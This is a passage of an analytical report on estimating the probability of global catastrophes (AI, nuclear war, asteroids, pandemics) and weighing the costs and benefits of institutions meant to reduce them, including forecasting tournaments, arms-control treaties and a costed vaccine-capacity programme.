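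Let *X* be the catastrophe and *A* the claim that the argument is sound. Then

P(*X*) = P(*X* | *A*) × P(*A*) + P(*X* | not *A*) × P(not *A*)

A safety report gives only P(*X* | *A*), the probability of catastrophe if its argument is sound. Suppose this is one in a billion, the argument has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being flawed, and the probability of catastrophe if it is flawed is one in a thousand. The total probability of catastrophe is then just over one in a million, about a thousand times the report's figure. For a loss of $100 trillion, the expected loss rises from $100,000 to about $100 million.

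The chance that a scientific paper has a serious flaw is probably higher than one in a thousand. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of papers if every paper received as much scrutiny as those in top journals, and many flawed papers are never retracted. Hospital staff get the dose wrong about 1–2% of the time, even though lives depend on it. Ord and colleagues suggest separately estimating how likely the theory, the model built from it and the arithmetic are to be good enough.

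Uncertainty about the argument could lower a moderate estimate as easily as raise it. But an estimate of one in a billion has almost no room to fall, so correcting nearly any error would raise it. For the same reason, the correction barely matters when the original estimate is large. If the report's estimate had been 0.1%, the numbers above would leave it unchanged.

A more serious difficulty is that nobody knows P(*X* | not *A*). If it were one in a million instead of one in a thousand, the total would be only two in a billion. The argument is a good reason to distrust a tiny computed risk, but it gives little help in choosing a number to replace it. A second, independent safety argument is more useful, because both safety arguments would have to fail.

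### Asking forecasters

Most published probabilities for AI disasters are people's judgements. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) warned in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* that ordinary forecasting tournaments are badly suited to estimating these probabilities, because feedback is slow and short-run events that can stand in for the long-run outcome are hard to find.

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, held from June to October 2022, was meant to produce better estimates. Its participants were 89 experts and 80 superforecasters, people with records of accurate short-range predictions. They made forecasts alone, then discussed them in teams. The organisers rewarded persuasive explanations and, for questions that would take decades to resolve, also paid participants for predicting one another's forecasts. The table combines figures from the Forecasting Research Institute's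 *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* with the AI estimates that Narayanan and Kapoor report. A catastrophe here means the death of more than a tenth of humanity within five years.

| Outcome by 2100 | Median expert | Median superforecaster |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from any cause | 20% | 9% |
| Human extinction from any cause | 6% | 1% |
| Human extinction caused by AI | 3% | 0.38% |

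Months of argument hardly changed the participants' minds. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) think this would be puzzling if participants had weighed the evidence methodically, but less so if they were looking to confirm what they already believed (*Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*). A smaller follow-up in 2023 brought together 22 people who disagreed about AI. The Forecasting Research Institute reported that the worried group put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptics put it at 0.12%.

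The experts were not a neutral sample, since about 42% of them had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, which takes these risks very seriously, compared with 9% of superforecasters. Wording can also affect estimates. In a separate survey, the public's estimates of extinction risk were about a million times lower when the question used odds instead of percentages. Experts are probably less affected by wording, but nobody has shown by how much.

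By September 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. Superforecasters and experts had both underestimated AI progress, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. AI systems reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, which superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance and experts 8.6%. Across four AI benchmarks, superforecasters gave the outcomes that occurred an average probability of 9.7%, and experts 24.6%.

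On all the resolved questions together, the two groups were about equally accurate, and participants' accuracy had almost no correlation with their views on long-run risk, so these results don't settle who was right about extinction. Shorter-range forecasts of AI have been more accurate. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that the median forecasts were right or fairly close on four benchmarks, but 20 percentage points too low on a fifth, which tests cybersecurity.

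The tournament's figures are now four years old. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that superforecasters raised their average rating of AI's likely impact by 2040 from 7.50 to 7.89 on a ten-level scale between summer 2025 and spring 2026. Experts raised theirs from 7.86 to 8.06 over the same period, so the gap between the two groups roughly halved.

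The institute published newer risk estimates in *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), based on a survey in May and June 2026. Respondents estimated the chance that AI directly causes a catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity. If AI progresses slowly, the median expert gives 0.08% by 2030 and 2% by 2100. If progress by 2030 is rapid, meaning that AI matches or surpasses the best humans at cognitive and physical tasks, the figures are 1% and 10%. Much of the uncertainty about the risk therefore comes from uncertainty about how fast AI will improve.

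### Whether such numbers should guide policy

Narayanan and Kapoor think governments should disregard estimates of the probability of human extinction from AI. They argue that a forecaster can justify a probability by pointing to similar past events or to a reliable theory, and that neither exists for extinction from AI, so any estimate is a guess. Even among the tournament's AI experts, the middle half of the estimates ran from 0.25% to 12%.

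They argue that a good track record would not help much, because scoring systems barely penalize people who exaggerate rare risks. They imagine one forecaster who always knows the true probability and another who is equally good but never gives a probability below 1%. If the two forecast separate sets of events with probabilities spread evenly from 0 to 100%, it would take around a hundred million forecasts to tell them apart under one common scoring rule.

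That number overstates the problem, because testers could limit themselves to questions about rare events. If someone assigns a 1% probability to events whose real chance is one in a million, about 300 independent questions would reveal the error, by the same 3/*n* rule as before. But Narayanan and Kapoor are still right about extinction, because there aren't 300 questions that resemble it and resolve within a few years.

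Narayanan and Kapoor also argue on political grounds that a state should not restrict people's freedom on the basis of beliefs that reasonable people can reject, so those who want to restrict AI development owe the public a justification for their risk estimates. A reader replied under the essay that uncertainty is a problem for both sides. Narayanan and Kapoor say restrictions would probably increase the risk of extinction, but it is hard to be confident of that if nobody can estimate the risk.

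The usual answer to critics of such estimates is that a government can't avoid acting on some estimate, because doing nothing is also a choice. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) makes this argument by citing the space shuttle *Challenger*, whose engineers also had no large statistical trials behind their warnings. Some decision rules don't use a single probability, and a break-even test needs only a lower bound on the probability. Narayanan and Kapoor partly agree, since they favour policies that make sense across a range of estimates and help even if the risk is negligible.

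How well this answer works depends mainly on the cost of the policy. The sceptics' estimate of 0.12% by 2100 is about 1 in 64,000 a year. At that probability, if the loss were $100 trillion, the running example's institution would provide only $160 million in benefits a year, far below its $2 billion cost. But an existential catastrophe could kill all 8 billion people. Counting those deaths, the institution would break even if each life were valued at about $160,000, a small fraction of the value rich countries use. A policy that had the same effect but cost $1 trillion a year would break even only at $80 million per life. So even the sceptics' estimate could justify a fairly cheap institution, but a very expensive restriction on AI would need a much higher probability. The disagreement among forecasters therefore matters most for expensive policies.

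The lower bound also needs its own support. Hellman's lowest figure for nuclear war covers only one route to war, so including other routes can only raise the total. But it still assumes that at least a tenth of serious crises lead to nuclear use, which someone who agrees with Tertrais could reject. For a collider disaster, physicists have upper limits on the probability but no lower limit above zero. Deriving one from the chance that the physicists are wrong would not help, since the same method would produce a lower limit for almost any imaginable disaster.

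## What an institution changes and what it costs

People who agree on the probability of a catastrophe can still disagree about whether an institution is worth paying for, because the formula multiplies that probability by the share of the risk the institution removes. The running example assumes a share of one tenth, which is no better supported by evidence than the 0.1-percentage-point reduction that Shulman and Thornley assumed for their package. The table shows the example's yearly net benefit for other shares, with the loss still at $100 trillion and the cost at $2 billion.

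| Yearly probability of catastrophe | Institution removes 1% of the risk | Removes 10% | Removes 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | −$1.9 billion | −$1 billion | $3 billion |
| 0.1% | −$1 billion | $8 billion | $48 billion |
| 1% | $8 billion | $98 billion | $498 billion |

A tenfold error in the effect changes the result as much as a tenfold error in the probability. Yet forecasters have spent months arguing about probabilities, while most estimates of the effect are guesses. The effect can also be negative, because an institution might make a catastrophe more likely.

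### From a budget to a lower risk

Government funding for the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) may make the world safer through several steps. The agency uses the money to send inspectors to check nuclear material and facilities. The prospect of inspection may discourage a government from starting a weapons programme. Fewer programmes should mean fewer nuclear-armed states, and perhaps a lower chance of nuclear war.

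A nuclear inspection agency's spending and activities are on record, and evidence sometimes emerges later about whether a government was trying to build a bomb. But nobody can observe a war that didn't happen, so estimates of how much inspections reduce the risk of war nearly always rest on an assumption. That reduction can be much smaller than the effect on weapons programmes. Suppose new weapons programmes account for a tenth of the risk of nuclear war, and existing arsenals for the rest. Inspections that stop half of the new programmes then remove 5% of the risk.

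People often cite a disaster that hasn't occurred as evidence that an institution works. Biological weapons have not spread as widely as many commentators feared when the Biological Weapons Convention came into force half a century ago. Richard Guthrie, who reports on the treaty's meetings, gives the treaty a major part of the credit in CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026). He may be right, but governments may also have avoided these weapons because they are hard to control and of doubtful use in battle.

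Years without a catastrophe also provide almost no evidence about whether an institution works. In the running example, the chance of fifty years without a catastrophe is 95.1% if the institution does nothing and 95.6% if it works as assumed. Someone who initially considered both equally likely should raise their probability that it works from 50% to 50.1% after fifty such years. It would take roughly 400,000 years of counting catastrophes to distinguish a yearly risk of 0.09% from one of 0.1%.

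Analysts therefore tend to judge an institution by the earlier steps. For arms control agreements, NTI's *What Is Safeguards Effectiveness?* lists the ability to detect a significant violation, the speed of detection and the response to the violation. The response mostly depends on other governments, so a larger inspection budget may achieve little if those governments would not act. War can also undermine inspections. In June, the director general of the IAEA (2026) described to the agency's board how the conflict in Iran and the Gulf had harmed the inspection system. An estimate of the agency's effect based on quieter decades may be too high today.

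### Who joins a treaty

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) is the best-studied case. Members without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and accept IAEA inspections, known as safeguards. In return, they get help with civilian nuclear technology. Only North Korea has withdrawn, and no country has produced nuclear weapons while subject to the treaty and its safeguards, according to CSIS's *Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons?*. Supporters think the treaty works partly by giving governments better information about one another, which makes cheating riskier.

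Because countries choose whether to join a treaty, comparing members with non-members can make a treaty that has no effect look extremely effective. For example, if eighty of a hundred countries have no interest in nuclear weapons, each of the other twenty might have a 10% chance per year of starting a weapons programme, whether or not it joins. If all eighty join, along with five of the twenty, members will start programmes at an average rate of 0.6% a year and non-members at 10%.

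A simple comparison of members with non-members can also understate the treaty's effect. Allies may press the governments most tempted to build nuclear weapons to join, so the members may include many countries that would otherwise have sought them. Nobody can sort the members by motive, because a government that secretly wants a bomb has good reason to behave like one that doesn't.

CSIS's *Statistically Identifying the NPT's Effect on Nuclear Proliferation* lists 13 statistical studies. Six found that members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty were less likely to seek or acquire nuclear weapons, and seven found mixed results or no significant relationship. Few countries have had nuclear weapons programmes, and those programmes are secret, so a result can change if researchers date or classify a handful of cases differently.

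The political scientists Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu made the most careful attempt to deal with self-selection. They estimated each country's chance of ratifying the treaty in a given year, then compared members with non-members that were similar on this and other measures. CSIS reports that they put the yearly chance of pursuing nuclear weapons at 6.65% for non-members and 1.14% for members, a reduction of 83%.

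Matching can only account for factors that researchers can measure, and the data do not include a government's private wish for a bomb. Fuhrmann and Lupu calculated that such a hidden factor would have to be quite large to reverse their finding, but a smaller one could still mean the true reduction is well below 83%. Their comparison also leaves out any effect on non-members, some of which may have felt less need for a bomb because their neighbours had joined.

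Even if the 83% is exactly right, a government can't use it directly in the formula. It describes membership as a whole, including inspections, technical help and pressure from allies, so it doesn't show how much an extra €10 million for inspectors would improve safety. It also measures the pursuit of weapons, not the risk of war.

### The evidence on treaties in general

*International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects* (Hoffman, Baral and colleagues, 2022), the broadest review, gathered 224 quantitative studies and combined the results of the 82 strongest. Treaties on trade and finance consistently did what their drafters intended, but those on the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, maritime issues and security had no measurable effect on average.

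Enforcement, such as financial sanctions or expulsion from a treaty body, was the only treaty design feature that seemed to help outside trade and finance. Provisions for complaints, oversight and transparency made no measurable difference, which is discouraging for institutions that inspect and report but can't punish. Poirier and Hoffman conclude in *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work* that new treaties without enforcement are unlikely to be worth the effort, except in trade and finance.

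Some treaties may have done harm. The studies associated the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child with worse human rights practices and more child labour. Poirier and Hoffman suggest that repressive governments may sign such treaties for the diplomatic rewards, knowing that ignoring them has few consequences. But self-selection may bias these results too. Studies also found larger effects when they measured from the signing of a treaty instead of its ratification. Poirier and Hoffman suspect that negotiation itself changes governments' behaviour, but self-selection could also explain the difference, since governments may sign once they have already decided to change.

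The review is a poor guide to how much a global risk institution reduces risk. To combine studies of very different outcomes, the team converted each result to a z-statistic, which is the estimated effect divided by its standard error, a measure of the estimate's uncertainty. A huge study of a tiny effect can have the same z-statistic as a small study of a large one, so the average z-statistic can't be converted into a percentage of risk removed. A finding of "no measurable effect" also doesn't rule out a small effect, and the institution in the running example needs to remove only 2% of the risk to justify its cost. The review does give reason to doubt any estimate made by assuming that a signed treaty will be obeyed.

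Better evidence is available when the outcome occurs every year. *Impact of the WHO Framework Convention on Tobacco Control* describes an evaluation that compares cigarette consumption after the adoption of a tobacco treaty with the earlier trend. It also separates the effect of tobacco policies from the effect of the treaty. Many of these policies work well in the countries that adopt them, but this doesn't show that the treaty caused countries to adopt them. For a treaty on laboratory safety or AI, too, evidence that a precaution works doesn't show that an international body would get more people to take it.

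### Asteroid surveys

Astronomers can measure the results of asteroid surveys unusually well, because they can estimate how many asteroids of each size exist and count how many they have found. NASA has twice asked a team of experts to compare the costs and benefits of a larger survey. The teams' reports are NASA's *Study to Determine the Feasibility of Extending the Search for Near-Earth Objects* (2003) and *Update to Determine the Feasibility of Enhancing the Search and Characterization* (Stokes, Barbee and colleagues, 2017). Both cover surveys that would find 90% of the potentially hazardous asteroids more than 140 metres across.

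| | 2003 study | 2017 study |
|---|---|---|
| Expected casualties a year without the survey | about 300 | about 180 |
| Expected casualties a year after the survey | under 30 | under 80 |
| Cost of the survey | $236–397 million | $750 million–$2 billion |
| Share of the initial risk from tsunamis | 53% | about 1% |
| Share from worldwide climate disruption | 30% | 95% |

Stokes and colleagues valued the 180 casualties and the accompanying damage at about $757 million a year. If these losses fall in proportion to casualties, a completed survey would be worth about $420 million a year, and even the $2 billion version would repay its cost in less than five years, before discounting. However, the search would take 9 to 25 years. The estimates also depend heavily on modelling. Between the two studies, tsunamis went from the main danger to a very minor one, mostly because researchers learned more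 about what impacts do, and the cost of the survey rose several-fold.

Finding an asteroid does not move it. Nearly every asteroid that astronomers discover turns out to be on course to miss the Earth, so the estimated risk falls, even though that asteroid was never going to hit. If they find one that will hit, the estimated risk jumps. Before the search begins, these possibilities balance out, and the overall probability of an impact is the same with or without a telescope unless someone acts on what it finds. The value of a survey is therefore

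expected loss × chance of finding the asteroid in time × share of the loss that people can then prevent

The survey would be worth $420 million a year only if people could prevent the entire loss from any asteroid they found. If they could prevent only half, it would be worth $210 million. NASA deliberately changed an asteroid's orbit in its DART mission of 2022, but the mission's leader, Nancy Chabot, has said that space agencies lack the money to keep such a defence on standby. Artvoice's *Asteroids Aren't New — But NASA's Budget Crisis Is* (2026) treats her statement partly as an appeal for funding. Even so, without a way to deflect asteroids, a catalogue would mainly help people to evacuate, which would do little against an impact that disrupted the climate everywhere.

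Searching for the largest asteroids gave the best value for money. Those more than a kilometre across carried about 90% of the risk, and astronomers had found 90% of them by around 2010, according to *The NEO Surveyor Near Earth Asteroid Known Object Model* (Grav, Mainzer and colleagues, 2023). Congress also wanted 90% of those above 140 metres found by 2020, but only about 38% had been found by 2023. At that year's pace, finding the rest would have taken more than thirty years.

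NASA plans to launch NEO Surveyor, an infrared space telescope for finding near-Earth objects, in September 2027, according to Universe Today's *The Asteroid Hunter*. Grav and colleagues expect it to make the catalogue of these objects about 76% complete after five years. Its price has risen from $1 billion to $1.6 billion, a figure that Artvoice attributes to NASA's inspector general. This 60% overrun is smaller than the uncertainty about almost any other institution's effect and would not by itself overturn the case for the telescope.

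### What existing bodies spend

The IAEA's regular budget for 2026 is €442.1 million, including €171.4 million for nuclear verification (*The Agency's Programme and Budget 2026–2027*, IAEA, 2025). Member states refused to raise the total in line with prices, which cut €51 million from the agency's two-year proposal. Countries also pay late, and an EU statement on the agency's 2025 accounts put unpaid contributions at €124.2 million, nearly a third of what members owed for that year. An approved budget can therefore overstate what an institution is able to do.

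The verification budget is roughly $200 million. If a nuclear war would cost $100 trillion, inspections break even by lowering its yearly probability by only 2 in a million. This is 1% of the lowest figure in Hellman's range, although that range is for a war between the United States and Russia, which inspections in other countries can do little to prevent. The low threshold is a good reason to have inspections, but it is much less useful for deciding whether to double them, because the most useful inspections probably come first.

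The Biological Weapons Convention operates on a far smaller scale. Its support unit relies partly on voluntary contributions for its practical work, according to UNODA's *Voluntary contributions support BWC implementation*. The Government of Canada's *Strengthening the Biological and Toxin Weapons Convention* (2026), for example, lists a grant of C$4.5 million from March 2026 to March 2029 to help countries in Africa, Southeast Asia and the Pacific implement the treaty. The money pays for legal advice, training and outreach. Organisers can count the resulting workshops and new laws, but the effect on the chance of a biological attack is much harder to estimate than the effect of a telescope.

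### Costs outside the budget

An institution makes others spend money that its budget doesn't include. Companies keep records for inspectors, laboratories install better locks, and governments hire lawyers to write new rules. In the running example, compliance costs of $8 billion a year would cancel the net benefit, even though the institution's budget stayed at $2 billion. Diplomats' time is also limited, and Poirier and Hoffman warn that negotiating a treaty can draw attention away from more important work.

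Rules that slow down a useful technology can cost much more than this. The world economy produces more than $110 trillion a year, so a rule that reduced output by 0.01% would cost at least $11 billion, more than the institution's $10 billion in benefits. Lashkari's objection to Jones, that slower AI also means later medicines, is about this kind of cost. It is easy to overlook because the people who would have used the medicines don't know what they missed. This cost is close to zero for a telescope, but it could be the largest item in the calculation for a body that licenses advanced AI or biological research.

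An institution can also create false security, which reduces the benefit in the formula. The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972 and then secretly ran an enormous biological weapons programme, so any government that relaxed its defences because of the signature made a mistake. Suppose the institution in the example cuts the yearly risk by 0.01 percentage points, but governments and companies then take fewer precautions, which raises the risk by 0.008 points. The net reduction is 0.002 percentage points, which equals the break-even figure.

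Rules may also outlast the conditions they were written for. The Biological Weapons Convention predates genetic engineering, and talks on a legally binding protocol to strengthen it collapsed in 2001. A working group has been trying again since the treaty's 2022 review conference. At the group's August 2026 session, its chair mentioned reports of AI being used to design viruses unknown in nature, and warned of a gap between such capabilities and the world's ability to govern them. By the second day, delegates had provisionally agreed on 90.6% of their report, but because the group decides by consensus, any one of them could still block the rest. CBW Events reports the chair's concern that some measures might have to wait for the 2032 review conference unless the 2027 conference could put them into effect at once.

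A government can guard against obsolete rules by giving them an expiry date, but the rules may then lapse while they are still needed. An institution's effect changes over time, so an analyst who assumes that it will remove a tenth of the risk every year for fifty years is also assuming that someone will keep it up to date.

### When the institution itself causes a disaster

The costs so far reduce the net benefit by predictable amounts. A small chance that the institution causes a catastrophe needs its own term:

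net benefit = (fall in probability × loss) − costs − (*q* × *H*)

Here *q* is the yearly probability that the institution causes a catastrophe that would not otherwise have happened, and *H* is the loss from it. In the running example, the first two terms come to $8 billion if the budget is the only cost. If *H* is $100 trillion, the net benefit falls to zero when *q* is 0.008%, or 1 in 12,500. If *H* is ten times as large, it falls to zero when *q* is 1 in 125,000. If *q* is any higher, the world would be better off without the institution, even if it cut the original risk exactly as planned.

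It would be hard to show that *q* is below 1 in 12,500 for a new kind of institution, for the same reasons that any rare risk is hard to estimate. But this objection could be raised against anything, so any estimate of *q* should be based on a specific way the institution could cause harm. A telescope can hardly cause a catastrophe, but a spacecraft that can push an asteroid away from the Earth could, in principle, push one towards it. A laboratory that studies dangerous germs to prepare for them could release one. A world AI authority with the power to shut down anyone's systems might fall under the control of one government or faction, which could then use it to stay in power indefinitely.

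Enforcement was the one feature that seemed to make treaties on security and similar problems more effective, but the powers that would let an institution stop a reckless state or company are also the ones most open to abuse. Courts, independent audits and shared control can limit that danger. In the example, if they cut *q* from 1 in 12,500 to 1 in 25,000, that would be worth $4 billion a year, twice the institution's budget. But if they also slowed enforcement so much that the institution removed only a twentieth of the original risk instead of a tenth, the lost protection would be worth $5 billion a year.

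## Pandemic preparedness as a measured case

Epidemics have happened often enough that researchers can use past events to estimate their probability and the losses they cause, which nobody can do for nuclear war or an AI disaster. They can then estimate the cost of a specific defence and calculate its net benefit. Each step needs assumptions, but researchers can check how much each assumption changes the answer.

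### The exceedance curve

Insurers describe rare disasters with an exceedance curve, which gives the yearly chance of an event at least as severe as any given level. A river might have a 1% chance per year of rising at least two metres above its banks, and a 0.1% chance of rising at least four. The return time is one divided by the yearly chance, so a flood of at least two metres comes once a century on average. The area under the curve is the expected severity per year.

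Marani, Katul and colleagues (2021), in *Intensity and frequency of extreme novel epidemics*, built such a curve from records of 476 epidemics since 1600. They measured each epidemic's intensity as deaths per year per thousand people worldwide. The 1918 influenza pandemic had an intensity of 5.7. COVID-19 had an intensity of 0.33 in its first 72 weeks, according to official death counts.

Only a few enormous epidemics have occurred in the past four centuries, and the world has changed greatly in that time. Marani and colleagues therefore estimated the sizes of epidemics separately from their frequency.

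1. For the sizes, they used epidemics from 1600 to 1945, because vaccines and drugs cut many later ones short. One formula, the generalized Pareto distribution, fits sizes that differ by a factor of almost 10,000. Among large epidemics, those above any given intensity are about five times as common as those above ten times that intensity. This is such a fat tail that the average intensity would be infinite if nothing limited it.
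2. For the frequency, they counted epidemics of all sizes between 2000 and 2019, and assumed that the mix of small and large ones was the same as before 1945.

Marani and colleagues estimate a return time of 129 years for an epidemic as intense as COVID-19 and 877 years for one as intense as the 1918 influenza. Like the extrapolations for asteroids and wars, these estimates depend on the past pattern continuing, and antibiotics and air travel could each have changed the mix of small and large epidemics. Epidemics may also become more frequent. If new diseases emerged three times as often, which Marani and colleagues consider possible within decades, they calculate that the return time for a 1918-scale epidemic would fall to 292 years.

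These are corrected figures. Marani and colleagues originally gave return times of 59 and 400 years. The journal's *Correction for Marani et al., Intensity and frequency of extreme novel epidemics* (2023) led to the new figures, which make both events less than half as likely. The corrected estimate for the 1918-scale epidemic is far outside the original 95% confidence interval of 332 to 489 years. That interval allowed for errors of up to 50% in the historical records but not for a mistake in the analysis itself, which is the risk that Ord and colleagues warned about in safety reports.

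### Expected losses from influenza

*Pandemic risk* (Fan, Jamison and Summers, 2018) used an exceedance curve to estimate the cost of influenza pandemics. Six pandemics since the 1700s each killed between 0.03% and 0.08% of the world's population, and the 1918 pandemic killed at least 1.1%. For the most severe events, Fan, Jamison and Summers fitted their curve to the output of existing models, including one made for the insurance industry.

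"Pandemic Risk: How Large Are the Expected Losses?" estimates that influenza pandemics kill an average of 720,000 people a year. Most years have no pandemic deaths, and rare, severe pandemics account for most of the expected loss. The paper values that loss at about $500 billion a year, or 0.6% of world income. Earlier studies that counted only lost income put it at about $80 billion, so including the value of the lives lost raised the estimate roughly sixfold.

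The losses are also uneven. High-income countries account for 28,000 of the expected deaths and lose 0.3% of their income, while lower-middle-income countries account for 390,000 and lose 1.6%. The countries best able to pay for preparedness therefore stand to lose the smallest share of their income.

### Pricing a vaccine programme

In *Calculating the Costs and Benefits of Advance Preparations for Future Pandemics*, Glennerster, Snyder and Tan (2023) start with the losses from pandemics and extend the calculation to a policy.

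1. They take the corrected curve from Marani and colleagues and cap it at 17.8 deaths per thousand people a year, based on the highest credible death toll for 1918. An epidemic at least as intense as COVID-19 then has a yearly chance of about 1%, or one in 105 years.
2. They convert each intensity into money. A death counts as $1.3 million, an estimate of the average value of a statistical life worldwide. Lost output comes from a line fitted to five past epidemics, on which doubling the deaths raises the loss of GDP by about 38%. Lost schooling adds another 72% of the lost output, which was the ratio for COVID-19.
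3. They multiply the loss at each intensity by its probability and add up the results. This works out at about $427 billion for 2021.
4. They assume that the expected loss grows by 1.6% a year, in line with income per person, and discount it at 4%. All future losses together are then worth $17.8 trillion today. A constant loss of $712 billion a year would have the same present value, and this is the figure they report. Deaths make up 73% of it.

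The two studies reach similar totals but disagree widely about expected deaths. The $427 billion from Glennerster and colleagues implies about 240,000 expected deaths a year from epidemics of every kind, a third of what Fan and colleagues expect from influenza alone. Glennerster and colleagues value each death at more than twice as much, which partly offsets their lower death count. They think estimates based on a longer history, like the one by Fan and colleagues, give too little weight to medical progress.

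Their label for a COVID-scale event uses the official count of about 2.5 million deaths a year. But they also cite an estimate of 21.3 million deaths over the whole pandemic, or about 7 million a year, and an epidemic that intense would have a return time of roughly 200 years on the same curve. The choice of count doesn't affect the expected deaths, which they calculate by summing over epidemics of all intensities.

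The policy is to build vaccine factories before anyone needs them. About two years passed between the detection of COVID-19 and the production of enough vaccine for 70% of the world. Most of that time was spent expanding production after regulators had approved the vaccines. The policy would pay for enough extra capacity to make 24 billion courses of vaccine a year, aiming to vaccinate 70% of the world within six months.

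The proposed capacity is large, about three courses a year for every person alive, because nobody knows in advance which vaccines will work. Glennerster and colleagues assume that 30% of the capacity will already be set up for a successful vaccine, that manufacturers can convert another 40% within two to six months, and that the rest will be useless in that pandemic. A third of the capacity is for mRNA vaccines, at $1.50 per course of annual capacity, and the remainder is for older technologies, at $3. The total is $60 billion, plus about $5 billion a year to replace 8% of the equipment.

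They compare the programme with a world that starts building factories as fast as it can once a pandemic arrives. To be cautious, they count only the next pandemic at least half as intense as COVID-19, whose expected loss has a present value of $8.4 trillion. With advance capacity, the vaccination campaign would finish about seven months sooner.

| Present value, in billions of dollars | Build in advance | Wait for the pandemic | Difference |
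|---|---|---|---|
| Benefits | 785 | 246 | 539 |
| Costs, after renting out idle factories | 50 | 15 | 35 |
| Net benefit | 735 | 231 | 504 |

The extra benefit is about 15 times the extra cost. It is only 6.4% of the expected loss from the next pandemic, so the result doesn't require vaccines to prevent most of the harm. The programme would break even if it prevented about 0.4% of that loss.

Companies have little reason to build vaccine production capacity themselves. COVID-19 vaccines sold for $6 to $40, while one study estimated that the capacity to produce one more course a year was worth $5,800 to society in early 2021. Governments have a much stronger reason, since even the United States acting alone would gain an estimated $61 billion.

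### Which assumptions matter most

Glennerster and colleagues changed their assumptions one at a time.

| Change | Net gain from building in advance |
|---|---|
| None | $504 billion |
| Vaccines can prevent 30% of the remaining harm instead of 50% | $288 billion |
| Pandemics are half as likely | $293 billion |
| Discount rate of 6% | $328 billion |
| Each death counts as $1 million | $399 billion |
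| Discount rate of 2% | $1,045 billion |
| No cap on intensity short of human extinction | $1,255 billion |

None of these changes comes close to making the programme a bad investment. For that to happen, pandemics would have to be 20 times less likely, or the share of harm that vaccines can prevent would have to fall from 50% to 3%. Even if the analysis placed no value on preventing deaths, the programme would pay for itself through the output and schooling it would save.

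Several errors at once could reduce the benefit further, as in the running example. If the benefit depends on three factors and each is half as large as assumed, it falls to about $67 billion, still nearly twice the extra cost. If each is a quarter as large, the benefit is only about $8 billion, which is less than the extra cost. Overestimates that large seem unlikely for the frequency of pandemics, where there is a long record, but are easier to imagine for the effect of the vaccines.

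The 50% in the table is a judgement that allows for the possibility that better treatments make vaccines less important, a new technology makes the factories obsolete, or many people refuse vaccination. Glennerster and colleagues separately assume an 80% chance that at least one type of vaccine works. The success of COVID-19 vaccines supports some optimism, but four decades of research have not produced a vaccine against HIV.

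The cost estimate also depends on the optimistic assumption that owners can recover 70% of the expense by renting out the factories to make other vaccines between pandemics. Without any rental income, the costs would rise by about $100 billion and the net gain would fall to roughly $400 billion.

Economic output is the least reliable part of the loss estimate. The fitted line implies that an epidemic as intense as COVID-19 reduces world GDP by about 1.2% a year, but the actual figure was 3.6%. For 1918, the line overestimates the reduction, giving 4.7% when the data show 2%. These errors have a limited effect on the total loss because deaths account for nearly three-quarters of it.

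The discount rate has a large effect because the losses grow over time. If losses grow by 1.6% a year, their present value falls by about 2.4% with each year of delay at a 4% discount rate, but by only 0.4% at a 2% rate. Lowering the rate from 4% to 2% therefore triples the constant yearly loss, from $712 billion to $2.1 trillion.

In the model, returns diminish as the programme grows but are still high at nearly twice the proposed scale. The first $30 billion spent on factories would produce a net gain of $303 billion, the next $30 billion would add $201 billion, and another $53 billion would add a further $201 billion.

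### What governments have proposed and paid

The G20 High Level Independent Panel's *A Global Deal for Our Pandemic Age* (2021) was the most prominent call for more money after COVID-19. Devex reported that the panel wanted $75 billion in international public funding over five years, or $15 billion a year. Future Care Capital says $10 billion a year would go to a new Global Health Threats Fund and $5 billion to bodies such as the World Health Organization (WHO), and that this would at least double existing spending. In 2022, the World Bank and WHO estimated that preparedness would cost about $31 billion a year, of which about $10.5 billion would have to be new international funding.

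These sums are small next to an expected loss of $712 billion a year. The panel's $15 billion would break even if it prevented 2.1% of that loss, and the full $31 billion if it prevented 4.4%.

Governments have paid much less. The Pandemic Fund, which the World Bank hosts, opened in 2022 and awarded about $885 million in its first two rounds of grants, in 2023 and 2024. That is less than a tenth of what the panel wanted its proposed fund to receive in a single year.

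The gap does not prove that the Pandemic Fund would earn the returns that Glennerster and colleagues calculated, because their estimate is for vaccine factories, while the fund mainly supports disease surveillance, laboratories and health workers in poorer countries. Those could be even better investments, since an outbreak that doctors contain early needs no worldwide vaccination campaign, but their returns need to be estimated separately.

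Governments' domestic spending on preparedness is harder to determine. The G20 High Level Independent Panel's *Closing the Deal* (2025) recommended a yearly tracker of pandemic spending and asked every government to present a costed plan. It suggested paying for these plans partly with health taxes and a share of transport fees. According to the Joep Lange Institute, whose adviser sat on the panel, the panel also warned that funding for global health was shrinking while the threats from pandemics and deliberate biological attacks were growing.

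The cuts are clearest in programmes against existing diseases. Human Rights Watch's *Donor Nation Cuts to Global Health Financing Affect Millions* (2026) reported in January that donors had pledged $11.85 billion of the $18 billion that the Global Fund to Fight AIDS, Tuberculosis and Malaria needed for 2026–2028. Nine of the ten largest donors had reduced their pledges, and the United States had cut its pledge from $6 billion to $4.6 billion. Although this money isn't meant for pandemics, clinics and laboratories that close for lack of it can't report a new disease.

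Cullinan (2026), in *Financial Boost For Global Health On Sidelines Of UN General Assembly*, reported that donors made several significant pledges around the September 2026 meeting. Britain offered up to £100 million to CEPI, a coalition that funds vaccine development. Governments also met at the UN that month to discuss pandemics. The United Nations (2026) had circulated a draft declaration in July, which recognised progress since 2023 but described the world as "still insufficiently prepared".

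### The Pandemic Agreement

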